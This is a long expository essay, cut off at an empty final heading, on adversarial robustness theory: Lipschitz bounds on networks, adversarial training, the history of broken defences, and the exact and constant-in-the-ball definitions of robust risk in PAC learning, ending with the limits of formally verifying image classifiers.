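# Smooth Predictors and Adversarial Robustness: Why the Theory Turned to Lipschitz Bounds

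## Adversarial examples, margins and Lipschitz constants

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a machine-learning model err. The best-known examples involve image classifiers, programs trained on labelled pictures to name what new ones show. An attacker alters a photograph's pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, and a classifier that labelled the original correctly mislabels the altered copy, often with high confidence. Researchers in adversarial robustness look for models that resist such changes and for ways to prove that they do. Some work with smooth predictors, models whose output can change only slowly as the input changes. A model's Lipschitz constant measures how fast its output can change.

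### How the problem came to light

Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, their history of the field, trace adversarial examples to work on spam filters in 2004, before the problem became famous. That work showed that a few well-chosen changes to an email could get it past a linear filter and still leave the message readable. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, extended the idea to nonlinear models, including neural networks. They treated evasion as an optimisation problem in which the attacker changes a malicious sample, within a set limit, so that the classifier rates it as harmless as possible. Their main target was a detector of malware in PDF files, and five to ten small additions got almost any malicious file past a linear version of it. They also made a classifier of handwritten digits read a "3" as a "7". They limited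 the total change to the image but did not claim it was invisible.

The neural networks in that study at first seemed much harder to evade. Biggio and colleagues attributed this to the networks' outputs being nearly flat over large regions, which left a slope-following search with almost nothing to follow. A modified search did much better. The same false impression of safety recurred a few years later on a larger scale.

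At the end of 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported the adversarial examples that drew wide attention, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For every network and every image they tested, they found an altered version of the image that was hard to tell from the original and that the network misclassified. One of the networks was AlexNet, which had won the ImageNet image-recognition contest the year before. In one set of pictures, AlexNet classified every altered image as an ostrich. The changes averaged about 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

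Random noise does much less harm. In the same paper, a classifier still got about half of the handwritten digits right under noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them, but it got none right under adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large. Accuracy on ordinary test images, even noisy ones, therefore does not reveal the weakness. Some of the digits altered to fool one network also fooled another trained on entirely separate data. The second network misclassified about 6% of them, against roughly 2% of digits with random noise of the same size. With somewhat larger alterations, the error rate rose to 43%, compared with less than 3% for noise of matching size.

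### Balls, scores and margins

An exact definition of a "small" change requires a way to measure size. A computer stores an image as a list of numbers, 3,072 of them for an image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes. A perturbation is a list of changes, one for each number, and a norm assigns it a size. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest single change. The perturbation ball around an input contains all inputs within a given distance of it, called the radius, as measured by a given norm.

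The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms allow quite different changes to an image. The usual budget for CIFAR-10 is an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, which lets an attacker change all 3,072 values in an image by up to eight brightness steps each. Another common benchmark, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, lets an attacker change a single value by half its range, or all of them by a little over two steps each. The position paper *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the norm ball as a proxy for visual similarity, and resistance within it as necessary but not sufficient for robustness. It adds that even this "toy" problem remains largely unsolved.

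A classifier usually computes one number per class and predicts the class with the largest number. The continuous map from the input to these numbers is the score function. The margin at an input is the gap between the largest score and the second largest. It differs from the distance to the boundary, which is how far the input must move before the prediction changes. The margin is measured in units of score and the distance in units of input, and a large margin does not guarantee a large distance.

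A wide margin shows that a prediction is robust only if we also know how fast the scores can change with the input. Suppose the input is a single number x, the average brightness of a picture on a scale from 0 to 1, and the two classes are "day", with score x, and "night", with score 1 − x. At x = 0.8 the scores are 0.8 and 0.2, so the margin is 0.6. The prediction flips at x = 0.5, so the distance to the boundary is 0.3. Multiplying both scores by ten raises the margin to 6 but leaves the distance to the boundary at 0.3.

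### The Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant supplies that missing piece. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, give the standard definition: it is the smallest number L such that, for every pair of inputs x and x′,

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

In words, the outputs never differ by more than L times the distance between the inputs. For a function of one variable, L is the steepest slope. Each score in the toy classifier has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Multiplying the scores by 10 raises both the constant and the margin tenfold, so their ratio doesn't change. Robustness certificates depend on that ratio. The function x² has a constant of 2 between 0 and 1 but no finite constant on the whole line, because it keeps getting steeper. The function |x| has a constant of 1, even though its corner at zero makes it non-differentiable there. A "smooth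 predictor" is therefore one with a small Lipschitz constant, and it need not be differentiable.

When a function has many inputs, its Lipschitz constant depends on the norm used to measure changes in them. Take a score that adds up 3,072 pixel values, each multiplied by 0.1 or −0.1. Its Lipschitz constant is about 5.5 under the ℓ2 norm but about 307 under ℓ∞, because in the worst case all the pixel changes move the score in the same direction. A change of 8/255 per pixel can then shift the score by 9.6. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that adversarial examples arise mainly because networks respond to their inputs in a largely linear way, as this score does. Earlier explanations had focused on nonlinearity and overfitting.

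A classifier, in the sense of a map from input to label, cannot have a Lipschitz constant. In the toy case, with "night" coded as 0 and "day" as 1, the label changes by 1 between x = 0.499 and x = 0.501 while the input changes by 0.002, a ratio of 500. Each halving of the gap doubles the ratio, so no L is large enough. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), states the general fact that every Lipschitz function is continuous, whereas a classifier that uses more than one label has to jump somewhere. The scores do not jump, and across the same gap the "day" score rises only from 0.499 to 0.501. When researchers speak of a Lipschitz classifier, they mean one whose score function is Lipschitz, and every bound of this kind is a bound on scores.

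### The first bound on a network

Near the end of their paper, Szegedy and colleagues had already applied this idea to neural networks, giving an upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant that Scaman and Virmaux credit as the first they know of. Each layer of a network takes the previous layer's output as its input. If the first layer can stretch the difference between two inputs by a factor of at most L₁, the second by at most L₂, and so on, then a network of K layers can stretch it by at most L₁ × L₂ × … × L_K.

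Each factor is easy to find. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant and replaces negative results with zero. Adding a constant does not change differences, and replacing negative values with zero cannot increase them. The layer can therefore stretch the difference between two inputs by at most the matrix's largest singular value, which standard software can compute. For convolutional layers, which apply one small filter across the whole image, the paper derives the same quantity using a Fourier transform.

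For AlexNet, the bounds were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers, and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three layers after them. Their product, about 793,000, is the bound for the whole network. It guarantees only that a perturbation of length 0.001 moves the scores by no more than about 793.

That number is only an upper limit on amplification, and the true value may be much lower, so it does not establish why adversarial examples occur. Szegedy and colleagues noted that large bounds do not show that adversarial examples exist, whereas small bounds guarantee that none can appear. That guarantee holds only for inputs whose leading score is far enough ahead of the others. They suggested penalising each layer's bound during training.

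Later work found that the product bound is loose and explained why. A network reaches the bound only if the direction that each layer stretches most is mapped onto the direction that the next layer stretches most, and in practice these directions tend not to line up. In an idealised model with random directions, Scaman and Virmaux calculated that the product overstates the constant by a factor of about π at each activation layer, or roughly 100 in total for a network with five linear layers. They also proved that computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for two layers, so no efficient method exists unless P equals NP. For a network already trained in the ordinary way, we are therefore left with estimates of the constant.

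In *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) argued that even an exact global Lipschitz constant can describe a robust classifier poorly. They noted that an ideal robust classifier has scores that are almost constant over large regions and change sharply between them. A global constant reflects only the sharp transitions, not the flat regions where most inputs lie. They instead bounded the slope within a ball around each input, and in their experiments these local bounds were up to eight times smaller than the global ones. Their objection is strong for networks trained without regard to a bound, but weaker for networks built to have a small global constant, which cannot have such sharp transitions.

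### Adversarial training

Most defenders took a more direct route and trained networks on adversarial examples. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its standard form, as a problem with a maximum nested inside a minimum:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for a training image and y for its label. S is the set of allowed perturbations, in their case an ℓ∞ ball, and the loss measures how bad the network's answer is. The inner maximum is the largest loss an attacker can cause with a perturbation in S. The defender chooses weights to make that loss as small as possible, which is the outer minimum. If this worst-case loss is small, the loss is small for every perturbation in S.

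The inner maximum is hard to compute. As a function of the perturbation, a neural network's loss has many separate peaks, and no practical method is sure to find the highest. Training therefore approximates the maximum by taking small steps in the direction that raises the loss fastest, returning to the ball whenever a step leaves it. The loss found this way can't exceed the true maximum. As Brau and colleagues point out, this means that training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, which doesn't guarantee that the worst-case loss itself is small.

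Mądry and colleagues had evidence that the approximation was good. They restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the local maxima it reached all had similar loss values. So they conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better, though they granted that isolated higher maxima might exist. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against their strongest attack.

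The method has since improved a good deal. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 98 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models at the 8/255 budget. The most robust classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly and 75.28% of attacked ones. The second figure comes from AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that Croce and Hein designed as a common test in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). AutoAttack includes only known attacks, so accuracy against the best possible attack may be lower.

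### The record of broken defences

That caveat matters because measured robustness mostly did not hold up. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) broke all ten of the published methods they tested for detecting adversarial inputs, which came from seven papers.

The next year, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from ICLR 2018. All nine were said to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the model, but none came with a proof. Seven relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients. They deprived the attacker's search of a usable slope, but adversarial examples still existed, and a search that got around the obstacle could find them. The team broke six of the seven completely and one partially. The other two were adversarial training and a close relative of it, and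 the team could not push either below its reported accuracy.

One of the seven defenses shows how large the error could be. It recoded each pixel value as a string of zeros and ones, and its designers measured 50% accuracy under their own attack at a budget of about 8/255. Athalye and colleagues reduced that to zero. Combined with adversarial training, the defense had scored 80%, but the new attack reduced this to 30%, which is worse than adversarial training achieves alone.

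Defences kept failing even after testing improved. By 2020 nearly all new defences were tested with adaptive attacks, which are designed against the particular defence, whereas almost none had been in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen of the recent defences they selected from leading conferences, using only well-known techniques. They concluded that the evaluations had failed to show the worth of the underlying ideas, not that the ideas were worthless. A later position paper, *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), counts more than 50 published defences that adaptive attacks have broken.

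A single successful attack can break a defence, but establishing a defence by testing would require trying every attack, including those nobody has thought of yet, so a proof is needed. Hein and Andriushchenko argued in 2017 that formal guarantees are necessary wherever a classifier is part of a safety-critical system such as a self-driving car. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) sought to end the "arms race" between attacks and defences in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*. They trained a small network for handwritten digits and certified that no attack changing each pixel by at most 0.1 could push its test error above 35%. That bound is poor compared with the error of under 2% that small networks achieved on clean digits in 2013, but it holds against any attack within that limit, including ones invented later.

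## Two definitions of robustness: correct nearby or unchanged nearby

To prove that no attack can succeed, we have to define success. The attacker moves an input x to a nearby point z, and the classifier labels z. We could call that label an error if it differs from the label the classifier gave x, from the true label of x, or from the true label of z. These three labels usually agree for a photograph whose pixels have shifted by a step or two, which may be why much of the literature left the choice implicit.

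Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted earlier papers by this choice. Szegedy and colleagues compared the new prediction with the old one, while Mądry and colleagues compared it with the true label of the original input. Diochnos and his co-authors argued for using the true label of the altered input, because only that comparison guarantees that the classifier is wrong about the altered input. The serious disagreement is between the two definitions that use a true label. Comparing the new prediction with the old one ignores the truth, so a classifier that is always wrong can score perfectly as long as its predictions stay the same when inputs are altered.

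### The two risks

Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, gave these two definitions the names used here and compared what a learner can achieve under each. Their inputs are strings of n bits. The distance between two strings is the number of bits in which they differ, so the ball B_ρ(x) contains every string that an attacker can reach from x by flipping at most ρ bits. The true concept c gives every string its correct label, h is the classifier that a learner has produced, and inputs come at random from a distribution D. The exact-in-the-ball risk is

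R^E_ρ(h, c) = probability over x from D that some z in B_ρ(x) has h(z) ≠ c(z),

and the constant-in-the-ball risk is

R^C_ρ(h, c) = probability over x from D that some z in B_ρ(x) has h(z) ≠ c(x).

The formulas differ in one symbol. The exact definition counts an error unless the classifier is right at every point of the ball, while the constant definition counts an error unless the classifier is right at the centre and gives the same answer throughout the ball. At radius zero, both reduce to the ordinary error rate. The same formulas work for images if distance is measured by a norm instead of the number of flipped bits.

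The day-and-night classifier from the previous section shows how the two definitions can give different risks. Suppose a picture is truly "night" below brightness 0.5 and "day" from 0.5 upwards, brightness is uniform between 0 and 1, and the attacker can change it by up to 0.1. A classifier that always gives the true label has an exact-in-the-ball risk of 0, but its constant-in-the-ball risk is 0.2 because the attacker can move any picture between 0.4 and 0.6 across the threshold.

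If the classifier's threshold moves to 0.52, its ordinary error rate becomes 2%. Its exact-in-the-ball risk is 0.22, eleven times the ordinary error rate, because an attacker can push any picture between 0.4 and 0.62 into the narrow strip where classifier and truth disagree. Its constant-in-the-ball risk is 0.2, the same as the perfect classifier's.

### What one must know to compute them

Estimating the constant-in-the-ball risk takes a labelled test set and a way to search the ball around each x for a point where h's answer differs from the correct label of x. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, show that this risk equals the worst-case loss targeted by adversarial training, if the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The benchmark accuracies in the previous section estimate it, and the 35% that Raghunathan and colleagues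 certified is an upper bound on it. The definition also works where labels are noisy and no true concept exists, with the observed label y in place of c(x).

For the exact-in-the-ball risk one must know c at every point of the ball, and nobody has collected labels there. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) gives this as its reason for choosing the constant definition: the exact one is typically not measurable. Asking people for the missing labels does not always help. Baum and Lang tried something similar with handwritten characters in 1992 and found that the images their algorithm wanted labelled often looked meaningless to the human labellers, an episode recounted by Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2022), in *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?*

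Both definitions are also hard to check when inputs are real-valued, because a ball then contains infinitely many points and no one can test them one by one, even with the true label of any point available on request. Gourdeau and colleagues observed in 2019 that a large margin or a Lipschitz condition might make the calculation finite. Both the classifier and the true labeling function would need such a property for the exact-in-the-ball risk, but only the classifier needs it for the constant-in-the-ball risk, which its designer can ensure.

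### When the truth itself fails the test

A classifier that is correct on every input has an exact-in-the-ball risk of zero at any radius, but its constant-in-the-ball risk can be as high as 1. The standard example is a parity function, which outputs 1 if an odd number of bits in a fixed set are 1. Take strings of four bits and let the set be the first and third. The string 1011 has a 1 in both places, so its label is 0. Flipping the first bit gives 0011, which has a 1 in only one of those places, so its label is 1. Flipping either bit in the set changes the label of any string, so the true concept has a constant-in-the-ball risk of 1 against an attacker who can flip one bit.

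Other classifiers have lower risk than the true function here. Gourdeau (2023) points out in her doctoral thesis, *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, that if all strings are equally likely, a classifier that always answers 0 has a constant-in-the-ball risk of only 1/2 against a parity function. A learner that minimised this risk would therefore reject the correct function in favour of one that ignores its input.

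Parity is an extreme case, since no function is more sensitive to single flips, but the same thing happens with monotone conjunctions, which are among the simplest functions in learning theory. A monotone conjunction outputs 1 if every bit in some chosen set is 1, and 0 otherwise. If the set has k bits and the attacker can flip one bit, the true label can change when all k bits are 1 or exactly one of them is 0. Under the uniform distribution, this has probability (k + 1)/2^k. The classifier that always answers 0 is wrong only when all k bits are 1, which has probability 1/2^k. For k = 3, the true function has a risk of 1/2 and the constant classifier has a risk of 1/8. Gourdeau proves that the constant classifier has lower risk than the true function for every non-constant monotone conjunction.

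The two definitions differ more as the radius grows. Once a ball covers the whole space, a classifier must give every input the same label to avoid errors under the constant definition, while under the exact definition it must match the true concept on every input, including inputs that never occur.

On continuous inputs, a classifier that uses at least two labels cannot keep its prediction unchanged around every point, however small the radius. Izza and Marques-Silva, in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2025), illustrate this with a linear classifier fitted to five numbers, with 0.0, 0.3 and 0.4 in one class and 0.7 and 1.0 in the other. It classified all five correctly and put its boundary at about 0.695, but an input at that boundary is not robust at any radius. Because every classifier that uses two labels has such a boundary, they conclude that a definition of robustness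 covering every possible input is untenable. They also doubt what tests on sampled points can establish. The first objection does not apply to the two risks, because they are averages over D and a boundary adds little to them if few inputs fall near it.

### When the two definitions agree

If the true label does not change within distance ρ of every input that D can produce, then c(z) = c(x) throughout the ball and the two formulas are the same. Diochnos and colleagues call this condition "truth proximity". *Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning* (2019) also states the equality.

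The condition is usually pictured as classes lying more than twice the radius ρ apart. Suppose a picture of a boat and a picture of a dog are at most 2ρ apart. The point halfway between them is within ρ of both, so an attacker can turn either picture into it. Under the constant definition, any label the classifier gives that point is wrong for at least one of the two originals. If every boat is more than 2ρ from every dog, no such point exists, and some classifier can have a constant-in-the-ball risk of zero.

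Pydi and Jog derived an exact formula for the lowest constant-in-the-ball risk that any classifier can achieve on two equally common classes. The inputs of one class are paired with those of the other so that as few pairs as possible are more than 2ρ apart. If S is the share of pairs that are still that far apart, the lowest risk is (1 − S)/2. When the classes are fully separated, S is 1 and the risk is 0. When every pair is within 2ρ, S is 0 and the risk is 1/2, so no classifier does better than guessing.

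Separation of the data does not quite guarantee that the two definitions agree, however, because it concerns only inputs that occur naturally, and an attacker can produce others. The true label must also stay the same throughout each ball. This seems a safe assumption for photographs at small radii, since a boat with slightly altered pixels is still a boat. Gourdeau judges that it generally holds for CIFAR-10 but is less sure about handwritten digits, where a few strokes turn a 3 into an 8 and some images could be a 1 or a 7.

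*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) compromises between the two definitions by counting a change of prediction as adversarial only if the true label stays the same. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) adopts a similar rule and adds a true label for nonsensical inputs, which can't count as adversarial examples. The true concept then has no adversarial risk, as under the exact definition. But a classifier that always gives the same answer has none either, because its prediction never changes. This risk therefore makes sense only alongside the ordinary error rate, so *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* minimises a weighted sum of the two.

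### Why no sample is enough

The choice of definition matters most when the classifier must be learned from examples, rather than given as it was so far. The usual framework is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. The learner receives labelled examples drawn independently from D and must, with high probability, output a classifier with a low error rate. The number of examples may grow only polynomially with the number of bits and with the accuracy and confidence required. The true concept belongs to a known class, such as the monotone conjunctions, but D is unknown, and the guarantee must hold for every D. Gourdeau and colleagues kept this framework but replaced the error rate with the exact-in-the-ball risk.

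Two simple concepts show the trouble. A "dictator" is a function that copies one bit of the input and ignores the rest. Let c₁ copy the first bit and c₂ the second, and let D produce only strings whose first two bits are equal, with the other bits random. Then c₁ and c₂ give the same label on every string D can produce. A learner that picks either has zero ordinary error, and no sample, however large, can reveal which of the two is the true concept.

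An attacker who flips the first bit of any such string makes c₁ and c₂ disagree, so R^E₁(c₁, c₂) = 1. Now take any classifier h at all. Wherever c₁ and c₂ disagree, h must disagree with at least one of them, so

R^E₁(h, c₁) + R^E₁(h, c₂) ≥ R^E₁(c₁, c₂) = 1.

Whatever the learner outputs, its exact-in-the-ball risk is at least 1/2 for one of the two possible truths.

A small extension of the example shows that the two definitions can disagree completely. Let D produce only strings whose first three bits are equal, and let h take the majority vote of those three bits. Flipping one bit of such a string never changes the vote, so h has a constant-in-the-ball risk of 0. But if the true concept copies the first bit, flipping that bit changes the correct label without changing h's prediction. This holds for every string D produces, so the exact-in-the-ball risk of h is 1. The definitions disagree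 because the correct label changes inside the balls, even though strings from the two classes differ in at least three bits, more than twice the radius.

The strings on which c₁ and c₂ differ never occur naturally, so it is fair to ask whether they matter. In discussing duplicated features, Gourdeau notes that an input in which two supposedly identical features disagree may not be a meaningful instance of the problem, and that it is perhaps unfair to expect good performance on it. But an attacker can create such inputs, and a spam filter is open to attack if it relies on the wrong one of two features that always occur together in natural data.

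Dictators are one example of a general result. Gourdeau and colleagues proved that, with no assumption about D, a class of concepts is efficiently robustly learnable under the exact definition if and only if it is trivial. A trivial class contains either at most one function or two functions that differ on every input, like "always 0" and "always 1", so one labelled example is enough to identify the correct one. For every other class, efficient robust learning is impossible in this setting even if the attacker can flip only one bit.

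The proof starts from two concepts in the class that agree on one string and disagree on another. If the first string is changed into the second one bit at a time, the concepts must go from agreeing to disagreeing at some step. So there is a string z on which they agree that is one flip away from a string on which they differ. The proof then uses a distribution in which each bit that matters to either concept matches z with probability extremely close to 1. A sample of polynomial size will probably contain only strings on which the two concepts agree, yet nearly every new input is one flip away from a disagreement. The inequality above then completes the proof. The result holds even for a learner with unlimited computing time.

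Under the constant definition, by contrast, every class of finite VC dimension is robustly learnable whatever the distribution, as Montasser and colleagues showed in 2019. The VC dimension measures how rich a class is, as the largest number of inputs that its members can label in every possible way. Gourdeau explains in her thesis that the difference comes from how the learner can enlarge its sample. It can take each training input, add all the points in its ball, and give them the label of the centre. The constant definition guarantees that these labels are correct, but under the exact definition they are guesses, because the learner has no information about the added points.

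This contrast largely explains why theorists adopted the constant definition, but the positive theorem can require a sample that grows exponentially with the VC dimension. Its basic form also assumes that some classifier in the class has zero constant-in-the-ball risk, which rules out problems such as parity. An extended form drops that assumption but guarantees only a risk close to the lowest in the class, and for parity the classifier with the lowest risk could be the one that ignores its input.

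### The threshold for monotone conjunctions

The impossibility proof uses a contrived distribution. Gourdeau and colleagues studied monotone conjunctions under a natural one, in which all strings are equally likely. They found that the class is efficiently robustly learnable under the exact definition if the attacker can flip on the order of log n bits, but not if the number of bits it can flip grows faster than that.

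An example shows why learning fails with a larger budget. Let the attacker flip 10 bits, and consider two conjunctions, each over its own set of 20 bits. A random string satisfies each conjunction with a probability of about one in a million. A sample of 10,000 strings has only a 2% chance of including one that satisfies either, so the learner will almost certainly see only the label 0, whichever conjunction is true. But about 59% of random strings have at least ten 1s among the second conjunction's 20 bits. The attacker can change the remaining bits to 1 with at most ten flips, making the second conjunction true while leaving the first false. The exact-in-the-ball risk between the two is therefore at least about 0.59, and whatever the learner outputs will have at least half that risk, about 0.29, for at least one of them.

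In the same example, a classifier that always answers 0 has an ordinary error rate of about one in a million, and its constant-in-the-ball risk is just as low. Under the constant definition, the problem is practically solved without any learning. This may mean that the constant definition misses a real weakness, since the attacker can produce strings that the classifier gets wrong. One could equally doubt that a string is still a small variation on the original after ten well-chosen flips have changed the true answer.

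The textbook algorithm already works when the adversary can flip on the order of log n bits. It starts with all n bits in its conjunction and deletes a bit whenever that bit is 0 in an example labelled 1. If the true conjunction is short, strings that satisfy it are common, and the algorithm can find it exactly from a sample of polynomial size. If the true conjunction is long, a typical string has so many zeros in the relevant bits that log n flips cannot make it satisfy the conjunction, so the label and the algorithm's output are both 0 throughout almost every ball. The proof holds for the uniform distribution and, more generally, for any distribution where two strings differing in one bit have probabilities within a constant factor of each other. This condition, called log-Lipschitz, limits how sharply the data distribution can change, rather than the classifier.

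In *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks*, Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2022) proved that the number of examples needed to robustly learn monotone conjunctions, or any larger class that includes them, grows at least exponentially with the number of bits the attacker can flip. The bound in *Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning* covers a wider range of classes but applies only to attackers who can flip at least about √n bits of an n-bit string. For a string of a million bits, √n is 1,000 and log n is about 20.

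The decision-list paper also extended the positive result to k-decision lists, which are chains of if-then rules that each test at most k bits. For any fixed k, these lists are learnable against log n flips under log-Lipschitz distributions. The paper leaves open whether every sample-efficient PAC learner automatically withstands log n flips under the uniform distribution, though the results for every class studied up to then suggested that it does.

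For some classes the threshold is far higher. Gourdeau shows that parity functions are learnable under log-Lipschitz distributions even against an attacker who can flip all n bits, because a learner can identify the right function exactly and then makes no errors on any input. Under the constant-in-the-ball definition, the true parity function itself has the worst possible risk, so the exact definition is not always the stricter one.

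### Letting the learner ask questions

Since the obstacle is missing information, Gourdeau and colleagues studied learners that can request more. Monotone conjunctions become easy to learn if the learner can ask for the label of any string. It starts from the string of all 1s, which satisfies every conjunction, and sets one bit at a time to 0 to see whether the label changes. After testing all n bits, it knows the concept exactly. But the string of all 1s is unlike typical data, and a person might not be able to label its equivalent in a real problem.

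A more realistic learner can ask only about points close to its training examples, but these questions help very little. Under the uniform distribution, the number of examples and questions needed to learn conjunctions still grows exponentially with the attacker's budget, and the log n threshold does not change.

A stronger kind of question does remove the obstacle. The learner proposes a classifier and asks whether it agrees with the truth everywhere within distance λ of a training example. If not, the learner receives a point where they differ. When λ is smaller than the attacker's radius ρ, learning without assumptions on D remains impossible for a wide range of classes, because the attacker can reach points the learner can't ask about. When λ equals ρ, it becomes possible for many classes. For classifiers with a flat boundary on real-valued inputs, however, the number of questions has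 no general limit, and the paper obtains one only by limiting the precision of the attacker's changes.

Gourdeau and her co-authors suggest that adversarial training is an imperfect version of this procedure, with an attack serving as the oracle that supplies counterexamples. The analogy works better for the constant definition, where an attack only has to find a point in the ball that the classifier labels differently from the known label of x. Under the exact definition, the attack must find a point where the classifier's output differs from that point's own true label, and the lack of those labels is what caused the original difficulty.

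### The choice between them

Gourdeau and colleagues preferred the exact definition as a foundation. They thought that the attacker's power should come from finding places where the classifier differs from the truth, and that a measure of error that can count the truth itself as wrong is an odd basis for a theory of learning. But their own theorems led them to end the 2019 paper by remarking that requiring correctness in an entire ball may be "asking for too much", because only easy problems under strong assumptions on the data would then be solvable.

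By 2022 the same group was treating the choice as dependent on the problem. The constant definition suits data with a wide gap between the classes, while the exact definition suits problems where much of the data lies so close to the true boundary that keeping the label constant would often make it wrong. This distinction seems right, and it mostly favors the constant definition for image classification at small radii. The case for the constant definition in applied work is more practical than philosophical, since it needs only the label at x, which is the only label a test set provides for that example.

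*Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (2025), by Lange and Vasilyan, uses the boundary volume, which is the probability that an input lies within distance r of a point where the classifier changes its answer. The robust risk is at most the boundary volume plus the ordinary error rate, because if the classifier gives some point within r of x a label other than the correct one for x, then either it is wrong at x or its answer changes within that distance. This bound separates accuracy at the data from stability around it, and it doesn't use the true labels of other points.

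Lange and Vasilyan apply this to halfspaces, which divide the input space with a flat boundary. For a broad family of bell-shaped distributions, their algorithm achieves an error rate close to the best possible and a boundary volume at most proportional to r. Its running time, d^Õ(1/ε²) for d-dimensional inputs and excess error ε, matches that of the best algorithm that ignores robustness.

In November 2026, *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* extended the result from halfspaces to every concept whose boundary volume is at most K·r at every radius r, for a constant K, when the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution. The running time is d^Õ(K²/ε⁴), which differs from that of the best non-robust method only in having ε⁴ rather than ε² in the exponent. Both algorithms are agnostic, so they accept data whose labels follow no concept in the class and may be partly random. The exact-in-the-ball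 risk is undefined for such data, because there is no c(z) to compare with.

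## Why correctness around every input is out of reach

The impossibility results for learning from examples assume that every input has a true label, even if the learner cannot see it. But nobody has defined the correct label for an arbitrary pixel array, so anyone trying to prove a finished image classifier correct throughout a ball lacks a definition of correctness to use in the proof. Even with such a definition, checking a network over a whole ball can take exponential time. In high dimensions, a tiny set of errors can lie close to almost every input, and some problems have robust classifiers that no efficient algorithm can find. Requiring only that the prediction stay the same removes the need for a definition and lets a designer avoid much of the computation needed for checking, but the limits from geometry and learning remain.

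### No formal definition of a cat

Engineers who prove software correct start from a specification, a formal statement of what the program must do. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a large recent example. The team, at Google, used AI agents to prove security properties of libsignal, the reference implementation of the encryption protocol behind the Signal messaging app. The proofs concern the compiled machine code, not a simplified model of the protocol. They run to about 6.5 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

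Cryptographers had worked out what the properties meant long before the project began. Forward secrecy, for instance, means that someone who steals today's keys still cannot read yesterday's messages. One can state this property precisely without describing how the code achieves it.

The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines that Lean does not verify, roughly one for every 250 lines of proof. These lines contain the specifications and a formal description of the processor's instructions. An agent drafted the specifications under human guidance. According to the company's announcement, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, human experts reviewed every specification, and the agents marked about one percent of the codebase for a second human review. The project took four weeks and found no new flaws in the parts it covered. When the team ran the system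 on older versions of Signal with known vulnerabilities, it detected them.

A proof of this kind covers only what its specification describes. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the verified program was a harness for one-to-one sessions and messages, not all of libsignal. According to *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code*, the verification did not cover group chats, the phone apps, key generation or side-channel attacks, which exploit clues such as timing.

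For photographs, no one knows what to write in the 26,000 lines. A specification of "cat" would have to divide all possible arrays of 3,072 numbers into those that show a cat and those that do not. Suppose someone wrote a program that could decide whether any of the ten CIFAR-10 classes is the right label for any array. Running it on a picture once for each class would give the correct label, so the program would already be a perfect classifier, though perhaps a slow one. Verifying a neural network against it would be useful only if the network were faster. Brau and colleagues similarly argue that to certify a prediction as correct, the model would need access to the ground truth when it makes the prediction, and that no current approach comes close to this.

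Some neural networks do have usable specifications. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes benchmarks whose specifications come from physics or logic. One network predicts how to run a power grid, and the power at each node must match the flows on the lines connected to it. Another estimates how many records a database query will return, and its output must not fall when its input rises. These properties only partly determine the correct output, and people can write them down because they concern quantities rather than the content of a picture.

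When a property depends on what an image shows, benchmark designers have had to use a proxy for the ground truth. In one benchmark from the same competition, a network generates a camera image of a vehicle at a requested distance, and the task is to verify that the vehicle appears at about that distance. A second neural network estimates the distance from the image. A successful proof therefore shows that the two networks agree, but both could be wrong.

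For image classifiers, the label of the original photograph usually stands in for the correct label of each altered version, as in the constant-in-the-ball definition. A person judges once, when choosing the radius, that changes of that size leave the label valid. After that, the test is whether the network's answer changes within the ball, which depends only on the network.

### What it costs to check a ball

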